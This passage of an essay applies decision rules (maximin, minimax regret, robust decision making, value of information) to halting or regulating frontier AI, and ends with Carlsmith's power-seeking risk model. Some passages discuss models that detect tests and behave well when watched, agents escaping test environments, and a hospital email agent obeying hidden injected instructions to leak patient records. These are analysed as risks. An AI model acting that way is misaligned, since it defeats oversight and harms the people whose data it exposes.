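The calculation uses no probabilities. The minister would still halt if the chance that alignment is hard were only one in a million, or if the benefit of proceeding were a million instead of 100.

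The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme version in 1989. A person who can't choose one probability may still be able to rule some out, which leaves a set. They score each option by its lowest expected value across that set, then choose the option with the highest score. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) notes that this rule, called maximin expected utility, was a response to Knightian uncertainty and the Ellsberg paradox.

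Ellsberg imagined two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. No single probability can explain this preference, because people who think red is less likely than 50% in the unknown urn should be glad to bet on black there. The preference does make sense for someone who considers a range of mixtures and judges each bet by the worst mixture for that bet.

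For probabilities from 0.12% to 20%, the lowest expected values are −120 for proceeding, −8 for safeguards and 0 for halting. The minister halts again, but by a margin of only 8. If the top of the range were 15%, the lowest expected value for safeguards would be 16.5, and the minister would choose them.

In this table, proceeding and safeguards both get worse as *p* rises, so the lowest expected value is always at the top of the range. The rule therefore amounts to maximising expected value using the most worried adviser's estimate. The decision then depends mostly on which advisers are considered credible enough to include.

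### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, the minister chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Gan (2026) credits this rule to Savage in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The minister needs to check only the two ends of the range, because each option's regret is greatest at one of them.

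| Option | Regret at 0.12% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 9 | 8 | **9** |
| Halt | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Under minimax regret, the minister chooses safeguards by a wide margin. This rule counts both disasters and lost benefits as mistakes, whereas maximin ignores the benefits lost by halting. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

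*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how good current policy is but has only upper and lower bounds for a proposed replacement, based on how people vote. The lower bound is always below the value of current policy, so under maximin the planner never adopts the replacement, even if almost everyone votes for it. Under minimax regret, the planner can adopt it if enough people vote for it.

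The margin makes the result for AI look more secure than it is. If the losses in the hard column are ten times larger, the largest regret is 1,920 for proceeding, 728 for safeguards and 88 for halting, so the minister halts. Slightly more than doubling those losses is enough to change the choice.

The range of probabilities matters just as much. If a third adviser says 50%, as Irving does about extinction, the largest regret from safeguards rises to 155 and the minister halts. If the minister uses no probabilities and compares only the columns of the original table, the largest regrets are 1,000, 400 and 100, and the minister again halts. Manski calls the underlying problem the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which Dominitz and Manski quote. Stronger assumptions lead to stronger conclusions, but people have less reason to believe those conclusions. A minister who excludes every estimate above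 20% gets a clear answer but has to defend the exclusion.

Under minimax regret, the decision can also depend on an option that nobody would choose, which many people think a good rule shouldn't allow. Suppose the third adviser says 38%. The largest regret is then about 96 for safeguards and 99 for halting, so the minister chooses safeguards. The cabinet now forbids proceeding without safeguards, which the minister wasn't going to do. The best remaining option at 0.12% is worth only 89, so the largest regret from halting drops to 89, below the 96 for safeguards, and the minister should switch to a halt.

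Gan applies minimax regret to a model of a frontier developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable systems. A regulator must set a fixed rule for this split before knowing how well safety research works. With the fixed rules tested, the regulator loses little by committing this early unless safety research also makes systems more capable.

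The model also shows that very different risk estimates can support the same policy. If the developer shifts extra computing power from customers to safety and uses much of it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one version and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also slows capability research. Gan says the scenario is built from risk judgments, so it is better evidence about how to divide computing power than about how dangerous AI is.

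### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle is a family of legal and political principles that differ in how much they require. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a modest version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to introduce a risky technology.

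The modest version rules out one bad argument, that the minister should proceed because nobody has proved that alignment is hard. It doesn't help the minister choose between safeguards and a halt. The stronger version leads to a halt until someone proves that alignment is easy, and there may never be enough evidence to prove that.

European law goes further than the Rio wording. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement that regulators can't choose precautions by economic cost–benefit analysis alone, and a court ruling that gives public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. The paper also applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which covers catastrophic outcomes whose probabilities nobody can assign. It concludes that this principle would justify regulating AI's existential risks without conclusive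 evidence.

But if a halt could let a careless rival take the lead, the strong version of the principle forbids the halt as well as the technology. This problem doesn't arise in the table because a halt is assumed to yield exactly zero in both columns.

### Should AI regulators follow maximin?

Law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues for maximin in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the website Lawfare. He says that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He argues that governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate roughly, such as those from climate change and pandemics. He applies the rule to AI and supports early legislation such as SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic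 safety requirements on frontier developers.

Tokson says a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. This claim did not hold for every wording of the question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the later survey supports it better.

His argument has two weaknesses that better survey data wouldn't remove. Taken literally, maximin leads to a halt rather than basic safety requirements. It supports a law like SB 1047 only if a halt isn't an option, as may be true for a state legislature. The worst cases are then −400 with the law and −1,000 without it.

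Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by looking at precedents, such as species that humans have wiped out and narrow AI systems that already outperform people. If he is right, policymakers know something about the probabilities, and using maximin would mean ignoring it.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but lists Knightian uncertainty among the circumstances that could make it attractive. He returns to that case in *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on uncertainty in regulation that discusses AI several times. He starts with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited a choice when all three hold together:

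- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a form of the precautionary principle. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the probabilities would choose the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible, so the principle doesn't require preparing for every imaginable disaster.

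AI comes close to meeting the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes but falls well short of the one about gains. *‘We simply do not know’* says that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates that it would take other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for forgoing autonomous AI until 2045. Sunstein also notes that earlier writers considered genetically modified crops and nuclear power good cases for maximin, and that these examples now look badly out of date.

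Critics of Rawls objected that nobody would follow maximin unless they were infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities. When they don't, preparing for the worst doesn't mean turning down odds they know to be good. But he accepts that the objection can hold under "bounded uncertainty", where people know that a probability lies within some range. A minister who is sure that *p* is at most 1% should object to a rule that leads to a halt anyway.

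Another objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In the table, a minister who halts is choosing as if *p* were at least 18%. Sunstein answers that we could infer probabilities from the behavior of his two Labradors in the same way, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. Friedman's approach doesn't provide evidence for the 18%, but it can still be useful, since a minister who learns that a halt implies at least that probability may want to reconsider.

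Maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and other serious hazards that may be up to 90% likely. If removing even one of the catastrophes is expensive, the society may have nothing left for the likely hazards. Governments similarly have to divide their attention among AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

The rule is least helpful when caution could also end in catastrophe. Suppose that if the country halts, a foreign developer might build an uncontrollable system, with a payoff of −1,000. Halting then has the same worst case as proceeding, and the minister chooses safeguards because their worst case is −400.

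But the −400 may be an average. If safeguards work in most hard cases and fail completely in some, listing those cases separately gives safeguards a worst case of −1,000 too. All three options then have the same worst case, so maximin can't choose between them. The minister would have to ask how likely each route to catastrophe is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sunstein doesn't reject maximin. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions. His position is close to Tokson's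 in practice, but it allows for cases where the benefits are too large to give up.

### Looking for robust options

The rules so far help a minister choose from a fixed list of options. Robust Decision Making (RDM) also helps improve the list. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed it at RAND from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They describe a robust action as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) writes that the computer models are meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

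An RDM study usually involves these steps:

1. The people affected and the analysts agree on the goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the combinations of conditions in which an option fails.
4. They show decision-makers what each option gains and gives up across the futures.
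5. They redesign the options to deal with the failures, and test them again.

A small version shows how this works. Let the probability that alignment is hard be 0.12%, 2%, 10% or 20%, and let the loss with safeguards in the hard case be 100, 400 or 1,000, which makes 12 possible futures. The table gives the regret from choosing safeguards in each.

| Loss with safeguards if alignment is hard | *p* = 0.12% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
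|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 19 | **128** |

Suppose the minister considers a regret of up to 20 acceptable. Safeguards keep regret within that limit in 11 of the 12 futures, compared with seven for proceeding and three for halting. They exceed it only in the future where the risk is high and the safeguards don't work. So the analysts might design a fourth option, which is to proceed with safeguards but halt if models start to deceive their testers and also get past the safeguards. This would be better than any of the original three if these warning signs are reliable and appear early enough. If a model can hide both signs, the fourth option is no better than ordinary safeguards.

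The figure "11 of 12" depends entirely on which futures the analysts included, so it is not a probability of about 92%. If they had tried more values of *p* above 20%, safeguards would have failed more often. RDM is more useful for finding out what makes an option fail than for scoring options by how often they succeed.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option no longer meets a minimum standard. If the estimate is 1.7% and the minister requires an expected value of at least 40, proceeding is acceptable up to a probability of about 5.5% and safeguards up to about 10%, so safeguards are more robust. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches outward from an estimate that may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. If the minister started at 20%, neither option would meet the standard.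 He also argues that info-gap is a form of maximin.

### Has anyone used RDM for AI policy?

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study of economic policy, tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The model separates automation that replaces people from automation that improves processes already run by machines. All the best-performing combinations strongly encouraged the second kind, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. The study reports both regret and the share of futures in which a policy meets its goals.

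Nobody appears to have published an RDM study of whether to train, release or halt a frontier model. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a 2026 project proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author knows of no one using the method for AI governance. It proposes a shared model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports. It compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for an Othello game by working out the opponent's most likely moves, a plan that is useless as soon as the opponent plays something else. An RDM team would instead test a strategy on billions of games and note the positions in which it does badly.

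Other work comes close. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for choosing which emergency capabilities a government should build, with priority for those useful in many futures and for cheap protection against the most severe ones. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* says officials have used an earlier set of its scenarios to stress-test policies across government, though these were written scenarios rather than thousands of simulations. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine US fiscal policy under several AI scenarios and say that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable.

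The gap probably has a practical cause. Economists have long modeled growth and employment, so Sytsma could vary the inputs of a fairly conventional model. A study of a halt would need a model of how developers, governments and perhaps AI systems themselves would respond, and running a bad model thousands of times wouldn't correct its flaws. Every decision rule also needs a list of possible outcomes, which Carpenter and colleagues doubt anyone can complete for frontier AI.

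### Matching the rule to the decision

Expected value suits decisions that people make often, when they can recover from losses and learn from records of past decisions. For example, if a developer's filter for ordinary fraud attempts is too loose one month, the developer can tighten it the next.

Maximin is most persuasive when the cautious option sacrifices little and the other options could do permanent damage. Suppose a developer could get nearly all the benefits of publishing a model's weights by running the model on its own servers instead. If publication might let someone build a biological weapon and nobody can say how likely that is, the developer has little reason to take the chance. The case for maximin is much weaker for a long national halt to AI development, where people give up a great deal and a rival's response could also be catastrophic.

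Minimax regret fits when too much caution and too much risk could both cause large losses, and people can defend a range of probabilities. It tends to favor compromises such as safeguards, but if a possible loss is large enough, it becomes as cautious as maximin. Robust decision making (RDM) is worth the effort if decision-makers have time to redesign their options and can change course later. A modest precautionary principle is useful mainly as a standard of argument, because it stops people from treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

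Some of these conditions are factual, such as whether a developer can withdraw a model, while others depend on what people value. A patient who needs a new drug and a parent worried about extinction might accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the minister should follow maximin or minimax regret. The choice also depends on who would suffer the loss. Many people expect an official risking other people's lives to be more careful than an investor risking their own savings.

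Sunstein writes in *‘We simply do not know’* that in the hardest cases "nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment". The minister therefore has to defend the choice of rule as a political decision. The public has more reason to trust that choice if the minister announces it before anyone has worked out which option the rule favors.

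## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

So far, the minister has had to choose using only what is known today. Often the minister could instead put off the choice and find out more. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence could change the choice and the improvement would outweigh the losses from the delay.

### What an answer is worth

In the invented payoff table, proceeding yields 100 if alignment is easy and −1,000 if it is hard, safeguards yield 90 or −400, and a halt always yields 0. Suppose the minister has a 5% credence that alignment is hard:

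- Proceed: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- Safeguards: 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 400 = **65.5**
- Halt: 0

Now suppose an infallible researcher offers to tell the minister which it is before the choice. There is a 95% chance that the answer will be "easy", in which case the minister will proceed and get 100. If the answer is "hard", the minister will halt and get 0. The expected result is therefore 95, compared with 65.5 without the answer, so the answer is worth 95 − 65.5 = 29.5. Economists call this difference the value of information. The answer is worth nothing if it arrives after an irreversible choice.

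Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test raises the alarm in 60% of hard cases and also, wrongly, in 10% of easy ones. After an alarm, the probability that alignment is hard is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095) = 24%. That is above the 18% at which halting becomes better than safeguards, so the minister halts. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 2.3% and the minister keeps the safeguards. The test therefore makes a difference only when it raises an alarm:

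- Halting in the hard cases it catches saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 = 12
- Halting after false alarms loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 90 = 8.55

The test is worth the difference, about 3.5. If it raised false alarms in only 1% of easy cases, it would be worth about 11. If it raised them in 20%, halting after every alarm would lose more than it saved, so the minister would do better to ignore the alarms and the test would be worth nothing.

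The value also depends on what the minister believed beforehand.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Choice without evidence | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Proceed | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5% | Safeguards | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | Halt | 80 | 32.8 |
| 50% | Halt | 50 | 0 |

A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would proceed even after an alarm, because it raises the probability only to about 0.7%. A clean result lowers a starting probability of 50% only to about 31%, so an adviser who starts there would still halt. The test is most useful to an adviser who starts at 20%, who would otherwise halt but could go ahead with safeguards after a clean result. So a worried person can have a stronger reason than a sceptic to want good tests, while someone even more worried can reasonably see no point in them.

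If each month of waiting lowers the payoff by 1, the minister with a 5% credence should wait three months for the test but not four. It would be worth waiting up to 29 months for perfect knowledge.

### The evidence dilemma

This calculation assumes that the evidence will still apply when it arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than evidence about it accumulates, which One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* calls "Faster technology, slower evidence". If a regulator spends a year testing a model and developers replace it after six months, the results describe a system that fewer people are using. The results may still partly apply to its successor, but the regulator has to guess how much.

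"Waiting for evidence" can mean letting developers carry on until the evidence comes in, or stopping them until it does. During the wait, people bear the risk under the first policy and go without the benefits under the second. Someone who says it is too early to regulate and someone who says it is too early to release may both want more evidence but disagree about what should happen in the meantime.

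### Paying to keep a choice open

One answer is to prefer reversible policies. Suppose research will show in a year whether alignment is hard. A permanent halt is worth 0, but a pause that the minister can lift when the answer comes is worth 95, minus the losses from a year's delay. The extra value of being able to revise a choice later is called option value, and it exists only while there is something to learn. If the research finds nothing, the minister faces the same choice a year later and has still incurred the losses from the delay.

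Now add a chance *q* that nobody can ever lift the pause. Ignoring the cost of delay, pausing is better than using safeguards now if:

95 × (1 − *q*) > 65.5

This holds if *q* is below about 31%. If the pause produces only the weaker test, the 95 becomes 69 and *q* must be below 5%. A minister who expects only the weaker test therefore needs to be much more confident of being able to lift the pause.

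Going ahead can be partly reversible too. Suppose the developer releases the model on its own servers and, in half of the hard cases, notices the problem and withdraws the model before it does damage. This halves the expected loss in hard cases, so safeguards are now worth 75.5 and the highest acceptable *q* falls from 31% to about 21%. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw the model in this way.

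Governments can also develop the ability to stop later without stopping now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, make this case for automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They want the United States to take "low-regret" steps now so that it could slow such research if the risks proved serious. They consider the uncertainty substantial and look for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The value of such measures depends on whether they would work when needed, so a government would have to find out whether it could enforce a slowdown.

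### Can a pause be undone?

Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey paper, thinks a halt would be easy enough to reverse. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also finds it odd to make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision in the hands of people today, as if later generations would be less able to make it. She admits that she may be missing something.

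In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress is driven by steadily improving computer chips (Moore's law) and rapidly growing investment. Investors put money in because they see progress, and the money produces more progress. If a pause breaks that cycle, frightened investors may not come back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

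This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not a permanent halt. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving, so repeating the work done before the pause would cost less each year. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Cowen points out in *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution* that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. His example is only partly relevant, because building a better search engine remained legal.

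Nuclear power in the United States is a more troubling precedent for Grace. Starting in the late 1970s, utilities went about 30 years without ordering a reactor that they later built, although the technology was useful and nobody had forgotten it. Other countries kept building reactors, so the halt was only national. A 30-year delay is short compared with humanity's future, but most people who are now 70 would not live to see the end of it.

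The length of a pause matters a great deal. Investors did not abandon the industry over OpenAI's 11-day pause. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday describe the opposite extreme, a ten-year pause in which chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones. Holliday calls this pause "temporary but durable". People could keep using today's AI, so companies would still have something to sell, which partly answers wolajacy. But nobody could lift the pause overnight, because manufacturers would first have to make new training chips.

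That slowness is deliberate, because if a government could lift a pause with one signature, companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for it and rivals would doubt that the pause would last. Making a pause more credible therefore tends to reduce its option value.

A country that pauses AI development might also lose its lead by the time it restarts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Rivals' responses are hard to predict, but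 these estimates suggest that holding back releases is easier to undo than many people assume.

### How long should people wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people already alive and assumes that, without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that everyone dies at once if superintelligence goes badly, and that if it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

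With a probability *x* of disaster, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the 40 years to only 60, the limit falls to 33%.

People can also delay a launch, so Bostrom's model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time. In a simplified version, an average remaining life of 40 years means roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk from launching is 20%, and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, or two percentage points. Waiting that year also means a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an 80% chance of success, a loss of two points. Another year therefore makes almost no difference at a risk of 20%, and people should wait only if the risk is higher. The next table repeats this calculation for other rates of progress,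 with one decision a year.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | None |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4 years |

Very slow progress favours launching at once because waiting barely reduces the risk. Fast progress shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk is extremely high and barely falls, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

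Bostrom then varies the assumptions. The wait generally gets longer if people care less about distant years or are averse to gambling with the years they already have. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. A medical breakthrough that stopped people ageing without superintelligence would allow a much longer delay, because fewer people would die during it. Bostrom also notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to want an early launch.

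The choice of whom to count probably matters more than any of this. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. He planned to include that perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but set it aside, and in the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept a higher risk.

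Some of the people whose interests Bostrom counts still reject his conclusion. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence objects that they know of nobody who has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. It suggests that such people would have better odds if they had their brains preserved in the hope that future medicine could revive them.

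The objection about consent weakens the surgery comparison, because a patient who accepts a 20% risk of dying in an operation does not impose that risk on other people, as a developer launching a dangerous AI would. Bostrom calculates what someone should prefer if they want only to maximise expected years of life, and many people also want other things. His calculation is still a useful reason not to treat delay as harmless, since he puts current deaths at 170,000 a day.

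### What only a finished system can show

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases, before and after developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. In the first phase, safety researchers can study earlier systems, develop theories and design methods that might work on more capable models, but they don't know exactly how AGI will be built. Once they have it, they can run it in a confined environment, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their research.

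He therefore assumes that safety improves very fast for weeks or months after AGI arrives, quite fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause briefly at that point, for months or a few years. In some, he would speed up the first phase to reach the second sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

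The plan depends on being able to hold a finished AGI safely without launching it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a system can cause harm before anyone launches it. A finished AGI would also be worth stealing, and its owner would be under enormous pressure to use it. Bostrom assumes the burst of progress rather than measuring it, and it may not happen if Irving is right that the evidence will come too late.

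Researchers can learn a good deal without building more capable models. They can count how often current agents escape from test environments, and compare generations of existing models to see which problems grow with capability. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that people could still use and study today's models if developers stopped building more powerful ones. But researchers can't directly observe in these models how a system behaves when it is more capable than its supervisors. A pause in training is therefore most useful when many questions about existing models are unanswered, as they are now, and becomes less useful as researchers answer them.

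Bostrom also models tests of the finished system. The decision-maker starts out believing the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%, not counting any safety work done in the meantime. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan in this model uses the test results to decide when to launch and when to keep working, rather than fixing a launch date in advance.

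### Deciding in advance

A developer can write such a rule before the evidence exists, in the form "if a test shows X, we will do Y." According to a statement carried by AAP, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights these "if-then" commitments as one of several practical approaches. They let a developer facing the evidence dilemma decide in advance how to respond to a danger, without stopping today or waiting until the danger is proven.

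In the payoff table, the minister would commit to using safeguards and halting after an alarm. This commitment has the same expected value as deciding well after the test. But 76% of alarms are false, so after an alarm, anyone who wants to continue can truthfully say that alignment is probably easy. Halting is still better because the loss in the other 24% of cases is so large. That reasoning is easier to accept before a company has spent billions on the model. If the minister ignores half the alarms, the value of the test falls from about 3.5 to 1.7.

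Commitments can also help people who disagree about the risk. The adviser who puts the risk at 0.12% would reject a halt after this test's alarms because too many of them are false. If the test still caught 60% of hard cases but gave false alarms in fewer than about 0.3% of easy ones, both advisers would agree to halt after an alarm. They would still disagree about what to do if there were no alarm.

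This works only if people can measure the trigger. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has since proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, meaning how badly they predict text before further training. That might show how fast capabilities are growing, but a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily more dangerous, so perplexity would be a weak trigger on its own.

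The test also has to work on a system that might recognise it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it notices, and this cuts the catch rate in the example from 60% to 30%. An alarm would then raise the probability that alignment is hard to only about 14%, too low to justify a halt, so the test would be worth nothing. It would still produce reassuring results most of the time.

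Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the warning comes before the damage and the promised response is possible. A developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept control of the weights. A government can halt training only if it knows where the training is happening, and Fist and Khan want this kind of preparation to begin early.

Companies also have to keep their safety promises when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. One company can defend such a clause, since stopping alone may achieve little. But if every company has one, the first to break its promise gives all the others a reason to relax their requirements. A law that binds all of them removes that excuse, at least within one country.

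Commitments usually specify what will stop development, and they should also specify what will restart it. A halt "until the model is safe" could last forever, because nobody can prove safety. A halt "until outside testers have repeated the failed test and found the fault fixed" gives researchers a target and investors some idea of how long they will wait. Such a condition would also make wolajacy's AI winter less likely, though testers would have to check that the developer had fixed the fault and not merely trained the model to pass the test.

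## What does an explicit model of the risk add?

A promise to halt after an alarm is useful only if the test measures something that could lead to a catastrophe, so someone has to explain how the catastrophe would happen. A risk model does this by listing the steps from an AI system to harm and giving each step a likelihood. The adviser who puts the risk at 20% and the adviser who puts it at 0.12% can then discuss the individual steps as well as their overall estimates. They may find that they agree about how soon anyone could build a dangerous system and disagree only about whether people could still stop it.

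### How to build one

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent handle its email and worries that the agent will send patients' records to a stranger. The modellers name that harm and work out the steps that lead to it. Then they estimate how likely each step is, given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented numbers for one year:

- A stranger sends the agent a message with hidden instructions: 30%
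- The agent obeys, given that such a message arrives: 20%
- The hospital's filter misses the outgoing records, given that the agent sends them: 10%

The risk is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%. If messages that fool the agent also tend to fool the filter, the 0.1 has to be the filter's failure rate for those messages, not for ordinary ones.

Next, the modellers vary the inputs. Halving any of the three would halve the total, so each input's importance depends on how wrong it could be. If the chance of a message could be from 20% to 40%, the total runs from 0.4% to 0.8%. If nobody has tested the filter and it might miss from 1% to 50% of such records, the total runs from 0.06% to 3%, so the hospital should test the filter first.

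*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* calls the first half of this work scenario building and the second half risk estimation. Touzet and colleagues complain that people who work on AI risk usually do one without the other. For example, developers measure what an AI model can do, but that measurement is an input to a risk model, not its result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls such a measurement a key risk indicator, meaning indirect evidence of the risk.

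### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model of this kind for existential catastrophe is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand their own strategic situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion. He worried that such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, because power helps with almost any goal. He then estimated the probabilities of six steps that would all have to happen for this to cause a catastrophe by 2070.

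| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
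| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | **5.1%** |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%, but Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no published account of which steps had changed. Carlsmith might have become more pessimistic about how hard safe systems are to build, in which case his estimate for that step would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% to double the total. Or he might have lost faith in people's ability to stop a system that was already doing damage, and a similar rise in the chance of permanent disempowerment could have doubled the total too. A funder would want to know which, because the first change would call for research on training methods and the second for ways of detecting and shutting down rogue systems.

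The final estimate of 95% deserves much less attention, because changing it to 80% lowers the total only to 4.3%, whereas changing the estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems to 10% lowers the total to 1.3%, and changing it to 90% raises the total to 11.6%.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the reviewers' median total was 9.15%, though their answers varied widely. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps at all.

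### What a spread does to the answer

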